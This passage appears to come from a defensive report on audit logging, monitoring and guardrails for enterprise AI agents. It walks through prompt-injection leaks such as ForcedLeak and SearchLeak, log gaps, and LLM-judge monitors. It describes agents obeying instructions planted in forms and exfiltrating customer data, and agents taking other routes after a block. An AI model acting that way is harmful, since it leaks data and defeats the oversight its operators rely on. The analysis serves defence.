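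Logs can also omit the policy engine's verdict on a call. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a test from December 2025, when AgentCore's policy engine was still in preview. When the engine enforced its rules, the log entry for a denied call gave the reason. In log-only mode, the entries didn't show whether the rules would have allowed or denied the call, so the tester turned on traces, which record each step of a run in detail, and looked there. A company that wants to use log-only mode to find refunds that the rules would wrongly deny should first check that it can find the verdicts.

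AWS has since made its records easier to search. *I tried out the new feature where Amazon Bedrock AgentCore trace spans* (Jinno, 2026) reports that since July 2026 AgentCore can deliver an agent's traces, prompts and logs to a single place. Before that, all agents in an account sent their traces to one shared store, while each agent's other logs went elsewhere.

### How long the records last

Microsoft keeps Copilot audit records for 180 days by default. For users with its most expensive business licence, it keeps audit records from email, SharePoint, OneDrive and its login service for a year, but it doesn't list Copilot among those services.

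This affects records of file access because, as Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains, Microsoft logs a Copilot interaction instead of an ordinary file access when Copilot reads a file for someone. If an employee with that licence opens the payroll file directly, the record is kept for a year, but if they ask Copilot to summarise it, the record is kept for only 180 days unless someone has changed the retention setting.

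Companies can extend the retention period to a year with the same licence, or to ten years with an add-on. The change applies only to records that arrive after it takes effect, so a company that discovers a problem in month five would have to export its existing records to keep them longer.

With AgentCore, the company controls the storage and can decide how long to keep the logs. Salesforce stores its audit trail in Data 360, and customers should check the retention period for their own account.

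### From event to containment

A hypothetical incident illustrates how long detection can take. At 10:00, the lamp shop's agent starts attaching the wrong customer's invoice to its replies, and it sends one reply every ten minutes.

1. **Event, 10:00.** The mail system delivers the first email. The shop can no longer prevent that disclosure.
2. **Record, 11:30.** The entry becomes searchable. Microsoft's *Search the audit log* gives a typical delay of 60 to 90 minutes for core services such as email, warns that other services may take longer, and guarantees no particular time.
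3. **Rule or score, 12:00.** Monitoring software runs its hourly search and finds an email that contains another customer's order number.
4. **Alert, 12:00.** The software notifies the person on duty.
5. **Triage, 12:40.** She finishes with earlier alerts, opens this one and compares the invoice with the order. It takes her 15 minutes to rule out a harmless explanation, such as a couple who share an account.
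6. **Containment, 13:00.** She removes the agent's access to email.

By then the agent has sent 18 invoices to the wrong people. Nine of them went out before the first record appeared, so no search or analyst, however fast, could have stopped those. Containment keeps the agent from misdirecting more invoices, but the shop can't recall the 18 already sent. It can ask the recipients to delete them and warn the customers whose addresses they contain.

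Only the delay in step 2 comes from a vendor's documentation, and Copilot is not among the core services that Microsoft names. The delay can be much longer. In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), researchers at Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells monitoring software, changed a Copilot Studio agent's settings and searched the log after 30 minutes. They then waited a full 24 hours, which they treat as the standard allowance for late records, before concluding that anything was missing. An empty search on the day of an incident is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

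AWS warns that its figures for an agent's processor time and memory use can also arrive up to 60 minutes late. A sudden jump in those figures might be the first sign that an agent is stuck in a loop. Companies rarely publish how long they take to notice a misused agent, so the vendors' delays indicate the minimum detection time, not the typical one.

### Fixed rules and anomaly scores

A fixed rule describes one event or combination of events in advance. For example, Datadog's ready-made rule *Microsoft 365 Copilot Studio Application Insights logging modified* raises an alert when someone changes where an agent's conversations are logged. The change may be routine maintenance, but an intruder could also be trying to hide what the agent does next.

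An anomaly score measures how far activity is from normal. If the refund agent averages about 40 refunds a day, with a standard deviation of 6, a day with 64 refunds is four standard deviations above the average. A shop that set its alert threshold at three standard deviations would get an alert that day. It would also get one after every big sale, when it ships more lamps and more come back broken.

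Both methods work only if the log contains the relevant fields. The security table that Microsoft recommends for searching Copilot activity records details such as the time, the user, the agent and the type of action. Analysts can use it to find an employee who suddenly starts using Copilot at three in the morning, but they would need another data source to find an unusual refund amount.

Records can also fail to reach the monitoring software. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), a guide from a security training organisation, identifies five places where a company has to configure Microsoft 365's logs. If nobody subscribes to the right feed, Copilot records never arrive, and no error appears. One commonly used table contains only about 40 per cent of the activity in the unified audit log by default. A company can test its set-up by performing a harmless, easily recognised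 action, such as asking Copilot about a file created for the test, and then searching for the record.

A false alert does less harm than a false block, because the customer still gets her refund while an analyst looks into it. The shop can therefore trigger alerts on weaker evidence than it would accept for a block, but only as many as the analyst has time to review. If each alert takes 15 minutes, 30 fill a working day, and any others wait until the next day.

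### Patterns across many actions

Most guardrails check a single message or tool call, perhaps with the conversation around it. A log covers months of activity, which makes some harms much easier to find.

Over three months, a fraudster might obtain 15 refunds of €60 under 15 different names, all paid to the same bank card. Each refund is below the shop's €200 limit, and a Dogwood rule can look back only 24 hours. A search that totals three months of refunds by card would put this card at the top of the list with €900, as long as the log includes some identifier for the card.

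Sequences of actions can stand out in the same way. The lamp agent normally looks up one customer for each email it answers. If it looks up 300 customers in one run, the number is clearly abnormal, even though each lookup is permitted and each tool response may be clean. Once someone notices the pattern, the shop could add a rule that blocks the run after, say, five lookups.

Logs also help reviewers check actions that the agent was allowed to take. After the manager told the agent to "refund everyone who complained about the lamps", a reviewer who compares the complaints with the refunds will find that some customers only disliked the colour. Reviewers can also use evidence that appears after the payment. If the "cracked" lamp comes back to the warehouse in perfect condition a week later, the shop learns that the customer lied.

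Reviewers can also search the log for a guardrail's misses. Suppose a reviewer finds that the agent refunded €190 for a €60 lamp because a customer's letter gave a false price. She can search for every past refund that was higher than the price in the order record, each of which the guardrail should also have stopped. She can also search for calls with no verdict to find what went through while the check was slow or out of service.

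Some actions bypass the agent's log. The shop can find these by comparing two independent records, as guardscope does. If the payment company's statement shows 105 refunds for March and the agent's log shows 100, five refunds either bypassed the log or were lost from it. This works well for money because the payment company keeps its own accounts. It's harder for personal data because a stranger who receives a customer's address doesn't give the shop a record to compare with the log.

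### Files missing from Copilot's log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file and reported its contents without the access appearing in the audit log. He was testing a new product that relied on the log, and he concluded that the gap could arise by accident in ordinary use.

Korman reported this to Microsoft, which rated the flaw "important", its second-highest grade, and told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft did not assign a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track known flaws. It explained that customers didn't have to do anything because the fix would reach Copilot automatically. On 14 August, it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

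The fix seems to have worked. On 22 August, Office 365 for IT Pros published a test in which the audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed.

Microsoft's reason for staying silent makes sense insofar as customers had no update to install, but they may have had old investigations to reopen that relied on the records. For example, a company that had cleared a departing employee because no confidential files appeared in his Copilot records would want to know that those records could be incomplete. Korman makes a similar point about US healthcare providers, which may rely on these logs to meet their legal duties. With the default retention of 180 days, the last affected records expired in February 2026, so most companies can no longer check them.

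The episode also shows why it matters which component writes the log. If the log of what an agent read is taken from the list of sources in its answer, it misses any source the answer leaves out. When the lamp agent looks up three customers but mentions only one in its reply, the log shows one. If the customer database instead writes an entry whenever it hands over a record, the log shows all three lookups, whatever the agent later writes, because the agent can get records only through the database.

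Korman had no access to Microsoft's code, but the missing entries are more consistent with a log of the first kind. Microsoft records a Copilot interaction when Copilot reads a file, so there was no ordinary file-access entry either.

A database log may show only that the agent's account read a record, not which employee or customer prompted the agent. The harness has that information, so the shop needs both the database log and the harness log, with the same run number in each.

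### Missing changes in Copilot Studio

Datadog's researchers found a different gap in August 2025. Microsoft's documentation listed the administrative changes to Copilot Studio agents that its audit log should contain, and four kinds were absent:

- changes to how users log in to an agent
- changes to the logging of its conversations
- sharing the agent with other people
- publishing a new version

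Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement without leaving a record of the change. The log would also have omitted the conversations that followed, because Microsoft logs Copilot interactions only for signed-in users.

Microsoft rated this gap "important" as well and fixed it by early October. Datadog Security Labs confirmed that all four kinds of change then appeared in the logs. But in November the researchers found that the logs had again become unreliable for two of them, changes to login and changes to conversation logging. Microsoft prepared another fix for January 2026, after which one of the two appeared some of the time. In March, Microsoft's engineers replied that they could not reproduce the problem, and Datadog published its findings with the disagreement unresolved.

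Datadog's ready-made alert for changes to conversation logging depends on one of these two records. If the record doesn't appear, no alert goes out, and to the security team it looks as if nobody changed the settings. A company can protect itself by exporting each agent's settings every night and comparing them with the approved version. This would catch a removed login requirement even if no log entry existed, though up to a day late.

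Datadog sells monitoring products that such findings could help sell, but its account includes Microsoft's replies with their dates, and Microsoft reproduced the original gap.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems connected with products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that only refunds lamps is probably not high-risk, but one that the shop used to sort job applications probably would be.

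*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The Act specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. For other systems, it doesn't mention tool calls, input values or guardrail verdicts, so a company could follow the wording and still have a log with too little detail to explain a bad decision.

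The company that develops the system and the company that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The developer's duty is in Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, and the user's is in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The company that uses the system must also monitor it, put a competent person in charge of oversight, and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk.

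Microsoft's default of 180 days is slightly shorter than six months, which is always at least 181 days. A company with a high-risk agent on Microsoft's platform should choose a longer retention period.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies often replace the model behind an agent or give it new tools, and they may well disagree with regulators about which of these changes are significant.

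## What did the controls do in real failures?

Since 2025, outsiders have reported at least five flaws in Microsoft's and Salesforce's AI products that got past preventive controls. One, an ordinary software bug, led Microsoft's Copilot to summarise confidential emails for employees at real companies. Security researchers demonstrated the other four, known as ForcedLeak, ShareLeak, PipeLeak and SearchLeak, to show what an attacker could have taken.

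### The emails Copilot should have left out

A company can use a DLP rule to keep Copilot from using any email with a chosen sensitivity label. In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot was still summarising labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), the first reports reached Microsoft on 21 January. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue", and a week later it was rolling out a fix.

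These customers had labelled their emails and configured the rule correctly. The rule still worked in other folders, and the employees' permissions still worked too. WFMD, a US radio station, quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the emails were "authored by a user" and stored in that user's own folders. Copilot was therefore summarising emails for the people who had written them.

Some of the text may have been written by other people. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include the earlier emails in the thread. If a company lawyer sends a manager a confidential opinion and she replies, her reply usually quotes it. Copilot would have left out the lawyer's email in her inbox but could have summarised the copy quoted in her Sent Items.

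She could already read the opinion, so any harm would come from what happens to the summary. For example, she might paste it into a chat without the label. A company that had promised to keep a client's documents away from AI tools would also have broken that promise, even if nobody else read the summary.

The fault may have existed before customers first reported it. WFMD says the fault began on 21 January, but Office365ITPros says customers first reported it that day. Office365ITPros also asked whether the fault had always existed or was introduced by a later change, and called on Microsoft to publish a report explaining it.

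Even experts could easily overlook the problem. Office365ITPros covers Microsoft 365 professionally, and Microsoft's advisory listed the Office365ITPros account as affected, but the author learned of the fault from a reader's comment. The fix had reached his account by then. When he sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it, Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents, which is how the rule should work.

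DLP reports show only matches, so the company's reports would have looked the same as in a week when there was little to block. Searching Copilot's audit log for confidential emails that no policy had blocked should have exposed the fault, unless the fault also affected the log. Under Microsoft's default retention period, the log entries from 21 January expired around 20 July.

A test with one labelled email in the inbox would have missed the problem, because the rule worked there. Office365ITPros argues that Microsoft should have tested Sent Items before release, since confidential messages routinely end up in that folder. A customer can test this by putting a labelled email in each folder and asking Copilot about each one.

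### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Salesforce customers can turn enquiries from a form on their website into sales leads. In 2025, the security company Noma found that a stranger could plant instructions in such a form. When an employee later asked Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, to process the lead, it would follow the instructions and send customer records to an outside server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10 and says it "could have allowed" theft.

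The Hacker News (2025) quotes Noma as blaming three weaknesses. One was poor "context validation", which presumably means the software didn't check whether the text in the form belonged in a sales enquiry. Another was that the model too readily followed unrelated instructions. The third was in the Content Security Policy, a list of the addresses a web page may contact, which should have kept the data from leaving.

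The policy would have blocked any address that wasn't on its list, but the list still included a domain that Salesforce had allowed to expire and an attacker could have registered. The check correctly matched the address to an outdated list. A Cedar rule fails in the same way when it compares a refund date with a false order date from a customer's letter.

SecurityWeek reports that an attack using the expired domain also had a good chance of going undetected, because Salesforce's own software trusted the domain. An analyst looking for traffic to unfamiliar addresses would have had little reason to investigate this one.

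Salesforce regained control of the domain and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. It promised that this would ensure "no malicious links are called or generated through potential prompt injection". Enforcing the list doesn't help if an attacker can buy one of the trusted addresses, so Salesforce also needed to recover the domain, and someone has to keep checking that the company still owns every domain it trusts.

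ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates Noma's report to 28 July 2025, the new enforcement to 8 September and the public announcement to 25 September. Most customers therefore had no chance to take precautions in the six weeks before the fix. To find out later whether anyone had exploited the flaw, they would have needed records of their agents' output from that summer, which Salesforce's audit trail has only for customers who had already turned collection on.

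### ShareLeak, which a safety check reportedly flagged

Capsule Security, another security company, found a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio in November 2025. An attacker could plant instructions in a SharePoint form submission and make the agent that processed it send company data to an outsider.

According to an article reposted on longform.social, Capsule found that data leaked even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious. The agent reportedly used an email action it had permission to use. Both details come from the researchers through second-hand reports, so they are less well supported than the existence of the flaw, which Microsoft confirmed.

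If Capsule is right, the detector wasn't the problem. It recognised the attack, but its verdict didn't stop the email. There are several ways this could happen:

- The check might only have logged what it found, as ServiceNow's guardrails do by default.
- It might have reached its verdict after the email had gone, like an OpenAI guardrail that runs alongside the agent.
- It might have blocked one step, after which the agent found another way to send the data.

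Each case would need a different fix. In the first, an administrator could change a setting. In the second, the harness would have to wait for the verdict, and in the third, the check would have to cover another route. A log with exact times would help to tell the cases apart. For instance, a flag recorded after the email was sent would suggest that the verdict came late.

Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026, 52 days after Capsule reported it, and customers didn't have to do anything. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws, gives Microsoft's rating as critical, with a score of 7.5 out of 10. It also shows that Microsoft assessed the flaw as "Not Exploited".

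At first, customers had little public information to guide an investigation. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official entry, appeared on 22 January. The short description that STAR Labs reproduces says that an outsider could view sensitive information over a network, but it doesn't mention forms or email. Capsule did not explain the flaw publicly until April. By then, under Microsoft's default retention of 180 days, customers could search records only back to mid-October 2025, three months before the patch.

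Claw Times, a secondary site that cites VentureBeat, claims that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. This may well be a misunderstanding, because the account on longform.social says that the data left despite Microsoft's safety mechanisms, and that Microsoft issued the patch after Capsule reported the problem. Claw Times also calls the patch four months old, although only three months had passed. Without a test of the patched product, its claim is poor evidence that the fix failed.

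### PipeLeak and a second way out

Capsule demonstrated PipeLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce and announced it together with ShareLeak. As with ForcedLeak, the planted instructions arrived through a public enquiry form, and the agent followed them when an employee asked it to review the lead. Capsule reportedly found no limit on how many customer records the agent would send, and the employee got no sign that it had sent any data.

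By the time of the announcement, Salesforce had been enforcing its list of trusted web addresses for seven months. Its reply to Capsule suggests why this didn't help. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had made human confirmation the default for actions that send email. If the data left by email, the ForcedLeak fix had a gap in placement coverage, because it checked web links but not email.

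Salesforce's fix for the specific scenario may leave similar attacks possible. Its human confirmation step protects more broadly because it applies before the agent sends any email, whatever instructions led to it.

But confirmation depends on the person who gives it, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. An employee reviewing a sales lead may do better if the screen shows both the address and the contents of the outgoing email, since customer records going to an unknown address would look odd. At a business like the lamp shop, the agent answers customers by email all day, so staff would have to confirm every reply, and the shop would have a strong reason to switch confirmation off if it could.

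Reports of these two flaws can make them sound like thefts. The title of OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, suggests that companies lost data, but the entry's AI-generated summary describes vulnerabilities that Capsule discovered.

### SearchLeak, where the cleaning came too late

In June 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in the enterprise search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. If an employee clicked a specially made link, Copilot could search her emails, calendar and files and pass the results to an attacker. The Next Web reports that the researchers combined three bugs to do this.

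Filters that screen links for known or suspected scams were unlikely to help. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) explains that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address. A company that uses Copilot can hardly block Microsoft's own site.

Microsoft's software also removes unsafe content from Copilot's answers, but Copilot displays an answer while the model is still writing it. According to the news aggregator Particle.news' *SearchLeak Turns Microsoft 365 Copilot Into One-Click Data Exfiltration Tool*, part of the answer could trigger an outgoing request before the software removed the unsafe content. More thorough cleaning at that stage would not have prevented the leak. The software would have had to hold back the text until it was cleaned, or block the request itself.

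A check on the request's destination might not have blocked it either, because the request went first to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which passed it on. A list of trusted addresses would probably include Bing, much as Salesforce's list included the expired domain.

The employee's permissions still applied, so an attacker could get only what she could open. For many employees, that includes years of email. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) adds that an attacker could also get one-time login codes. The attacker would use such a code within minutes, probably before the audit log entry became searchable, so after-the-fact detection would usually come too late to stop its use.

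The employee was unlikely to raise the alarm herself. According to ThreatCluster's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data*, she would see only Copilot's usual thinking indicator.

Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in early June, before Varonis published its findings on 15 June. ThreatCluster reports that Varonis had only demonstrated the attack and that there was no sign of anyone using it. Fixing any one of the three bugs would have broken this chain, but a bug left unfixed could become part of another.

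### The controls in each case

| Case | Preventive control | What it did | Who found the flaw | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot DLP fault | DLP rule for labelled email | Failed in two folders | Customers | Corrected the code |
| ForcedLeak | List of permitted addresses | Trusted an expired domain | Noma | Recovered the domain and enforced trusted addresses |
| ShareLeak | Check for suspicious behaviour | Reportedly flagged the behaviour but didn't stop it | Capsule | Patched Copilot Studio |
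| PipeLeak | List of trusted addresses | Probably didn't cover email | Capsule | Fixed the reported scenario and made confirmation of emails the default |
| SearchLeak | Link filters | Unlikely to flag a genuine Microsoft address | Varonis | Fixed the flaw on its servers |
| SearchLeak | Cleaning of answers | Ran after the data had left | Varonis | The same fix |

A more accurate classifier would probably not have prevented most of these failures. In ShareLeak, the classifier reportedly classified the input correctly. The DLP rule depended on a label that was already on the email, and the address list needed maintenance. The cleaning step in SearchLeak needed to run earlier. A better detector for planted instructions might have stopped ForcedLeak or PipeLeak at the form, but only if detection had blocked the agent.

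### Why five cases say little about frequency

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because there is no count of the attempts the same controls stopped, and blocked attacks rarely make the news. The number of companies exposed is also unclear. Office365ITPros puts Microsoft 365 Copilot at 15 million paid seats, but the DLP fault could affect only companies that had set up the label rule.

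Which flaws become known also depends on who looks for them and what vendors disclose. Noma, Capsule and Varonis all sell security products, so they have good reason to examine widely used software from large vendors. Microsoft appears in three of the five cases, but that doesn't mean its agents are less safe than those of a small vendor that no researcher has tested. Salesforce reportedly assigned no public identifier to PipeLeak, so a security team that tracks flaws by identifier could have missed it. People outside the vendor found all five flaws, but a vendor that finds and fixes a flaw itself may never mention it.

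The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none took place. If attackers had used one of these flaws against five companies, and each company had a 10 per cent chance of noticing, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none of them noticed. The chance of noticing an attack that used ForcedLeak might have been even lower, because the data would have gone to a trusted address.

Severity scores measure what an attacker could do with a flaw, not how often anyone does it, so they don't fill this gap. They also aren't very precise. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

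All five cases concern confidential data, and four of them require an attacker. None involves an ordinary mistake, such as an agent paying the wrong customer because it misread a date. Security researchers don't usually look for such mistakes, and a business that finds one will probably correct the payment and tell no one. These may be the most common failures for a business whose agent mainly pays refunds, but security disclosures contain almost no information about them.

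In October 2026, hackers stole US$6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, reports that the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to get from one engineer's computer to two others, and that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. In his account of Binance's findings, he doesn't specify what those controls were, so the theft can't be compared with the cases in the table.

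## Which rules should be enforced before the action, and which checked afterwards?

The leaks through Microsoft's and Salesforce's products broke rules that a check could have enforced in time, if it had been in the right place or used an up-to-date list. Some other rules cannot be enforced by any check that has to decide before the action. A company should identify which of its rules these are before it compares the drawbacks of blocking with those of reviewing later.

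### What a check can know in time

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far and the step it is about to take. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules where every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can put it right.

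One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until the program does, then blocks any attempt to send.

The rule that a seller must deliver whatever a customer has paid for is different, because a monitor can't force the seller to act. It can forbid him to do anything else until he delivers, but he can still do nothing. The seller hasn't broken the rule however long the customer waits, because he may still deliver.

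Adding a deadline to a rule doesn't necessarily make it enforceable. "Answer every complaint within two days" is a safety property because it has a definite moment of violation, but the monitor can't stop the deadline from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore separates the actions a mechanism can control from those it can only observe.

Some rules can't be judged from one run. Whether an agent's answers give away a secret depends on what it would have answered if the secret had been different. The lamp shop could test this by running its agent twice with different staff notes and comparing the replies, but a check on a live run can use only one set of notes.

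### Spending caps and later confirmations

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends Schneider's result to agents whose actions can't be undone. For a check to stop every violation and never interfere with a sequence of actions that obeys the rule, the rule must be a safety property and the check must be able to keep track of the facts it needs.

A spending cap meets both conditions. Suppose the shop limits refunds to €200 per customer per day. The check adds each proposed refund to the customer's total for the day and blocks it if the sum exceeds €200. A customer who has already received €150 that day can get another €50 but not €60. The check makes no errors as long as the amounts and the date are right and every refund passes through it. The total must also carry over between sessions, and the totals in Amazon's Dogwood rules don't.

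The rule "every payment is later confirmed" fails the first condition because the check must block or allow a payment before anyone has confirmed it. If the check blocks the payment, it may stop one that someone would have confirmed, which the rule allows. If it lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and the money will already have gone.

In older theory, the monitor solves this problem by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, then releasing both. That works if a manager confirms the payment, but not if the customer has to confirm that she received the money. When it works, the company has in effect adopted a stricter rule, "no payment without prior confirmation", which a check can enforce. As Schneider points out, enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but may block acceptable actions too.

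For the lamp shop, the results sort its rules roughly as follows:

| Rule | Can a check decide before the action? | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| No customer gets more than €200 in refunds a day | Yes, exactly | Block |
| No marketing email to a customer who has opted out | Yes, exactly | Block |
| No customer's personal data goes to a stranger | Only by judgement | Block, review or both |
| Every refunded lamp comes back to the warehouse | No | List the missing lamps each week |
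| Every complaint gets an answer within two days | No | Alert staff after one day |

The shop could make the fourth rule enforceable by paying only after the lamp arrives. Honest customers would then wait longer for their money, and the shop would have to pay return postage on broken lamps.

Ray also examined whether software can tell in advance that a rule will never block anything, which usually means its author made a mistake. Software can do this for caps and quotas, where totals only go up and the rule compares each with a fixed limit. If the rules can use two totals that go down as well as up, no program can do it in every case, so a company that wants its rules analysed automatically has a reason to keep them simple.

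### Rules that need judgement

A classifier has to estimate whether an email contains personal data that its recipient shouldn't have, because a counter can't determine this. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show the limits of any such estimate.

Suppose a check grades outgoing emails, and the shop knows how the grades fall:

| Grade | Share of harmful emails | Share of harmless emails |
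|---|---|---|
| High risk | 80% | 2% |
| Medium risk | 15% | 18% |
| Low risk | 5% | 80% |

Blocking only high-risk emails misses 20 per cent of harmful emails and blocks 2 per cent of harmless ones. Blocking medium-risk emails as well cuts the misses to 5 per cent but raises the false blocks to 20 per cent. To miss 10 per cent, the shop could block every high-risk email and a random two-thirds of the medium-risk ones, which would block 14 per cent of harmless emails. No rule that uses only these risk grades can block fewer harmless emails at that miss rate. Plotting the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate gives a curve, and the shop can only choose a point on or above it.

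More information can lower the curve. If the check's input also included whether the recipient's address was in the order record, the check could probably clear many of the medium-risk emails. Extra information never makes the best possible rule worse, but a particular model may use it badly.

Ray's experiments illustrate both points. In the first, 23 language models acted as judges and scored the same 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Ray measured how often each judge scored a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their results ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models weren't reliably better.

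Ray then tried to set each judge's threshold so that it would miss at most 5 per cent of harmful instructions. The method needs at least 19 harmful examples to support that target, but each half of the data had only 17 or 18, so the method set all 23 judges to block everything. With a target of 10 per cent, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed 1 per cent of harmful instructions but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless ones.

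These are poor results, but the judges had a hard task. They saw only the instructions, without the conversation or the tool call, and an attacker's goal can read much like an ordinary request. In another test, Ray paired identical tool calls and varied only whether the instruction came from the user or from data the agent had read. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 of 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 and gave both calls the same score in the rest.

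Misleading wording can also fool checks that read text, but it would not affect a spending cap, which compares numbers. When Ray added one short misleading phrase to the harmful instructions, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested.

### A block changes what the agent does next

The curve describes a single decision, but an agent usually continues after a block, and its next request may be one it would never have made otherwise.

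Ray measured this by running a small open model as the agent on 949 AgentDojo tasks that contained planted instructions, first without a check and then with each of two judges blocking tool calls:

| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

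The smaller judge stopped most of the attacks because it blocked most calls. In the 560 office tasks, it blocked 85 per cent of calls, although no attack succeeded there even without a check. This cut the share of completed tasks from 26 to 16 per cent. The larger judge did little harm, but its effect on attacks may have been due to chance.

In a separate set of 389 runs, Ray compared each task with and without the check. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the check, and five succeeded only with it. In those five, the block led the agent to take different steps, which allowed the attack to succeed. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, so the check caused nearly as many successful attacks as it prevented.

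A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still stayed within the limit.

Harnesses can reduce the problem by limiting retries. Anthropic's coding agent stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, the harness ends the run.

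Ray also proved that you can't predict this effect from records of unguarded runs. Two agents may behave identically until something blocks them, and then one gives up while the other tries a new violation. So a simulation can't show how much harm a guardrail would prevent.

### What each choice costs per call

For rules that need judgement, the choice between blocking and reviewing depends on money as well as error rates. A simple estimate needs seven quantities:

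- *p*, the chance that a call is harmful
- *L*, the loss if a harmful call takes effect
- *α*, the false-block rate
- *β*, the miss rate
- *c*, the cost of one false block
- *d*, the chance that a later review detects the harm
- *r*, the share of the loss that the company can then recover

Reviewing also costs an amount *k* for every call.

Blocking costs an average of p·β·L + (1−p)·α·c per call, where p is the share of calls that are harmful, β is the share of harmful calls the block misses, L is the loss from a harmful call, α is the share of harmless calls it stops, and c is the cost of stopping a harmless call. Letting every call through and reviewing later costs an average of p·L·(1−d·r) + k per call, where d is the share of harmful calls the review detects, r is the share of the loss recovered after detection, and k is the cost of review per call.

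In an invented example, one call in 1,000 is harmful. A check before the action wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless calls and misses 10 per cent of harmful ones, and each false block costs $5. A later review detects 80 per cent of harms and costs one cent per call.

If the shop can recover 90 per cent of a $500 refund, blocking and reviewing each cost about $0.15. Blocking costs $0.05 for misses and $0.10 for false blocks, while reviewing costs $0.14 for unrecovered losses and $0.01 for the review itself.

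If a data leak would cost the shop $50,000 and the shop could recover only 10 per cent of that, blocking costs about $5.10 per call and reviewing costs about $46. Reviewing costs more because detecting a leak after the data has gone does little to reduce the loss.

The shop can also do both. The review then finds some of the harm that the check missed, and the cost is p·β·L·(1−d·r) + (1−p)·α·c + k.

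| Harmful action | Recoverable | Block only | Review only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 refund | 90% | $0.11 | $0.03 | $0.11 |
| $500 refund | 90% | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.12 |
| $50,000 leak | 10% | $5.10 | $46.01 | $4.71 |

For an ordinary lamp refund, reviewing afterwards is the cheapest choice, because nearly all the cost of blocking comes from annoying honest customers. For refunds above about $500, blocking costs less than reviewing. If the shop could not recover any money, that threshold would fall to about $100.

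If a check can enforce a rule exactly, it never blocks a permitted action or misses a violation, so enforcing the rule beforehand has almost no downside, whatever the size of the loss it prevents. The shop should therefore block refunds above its cap even when they are small and easy to reclaim.

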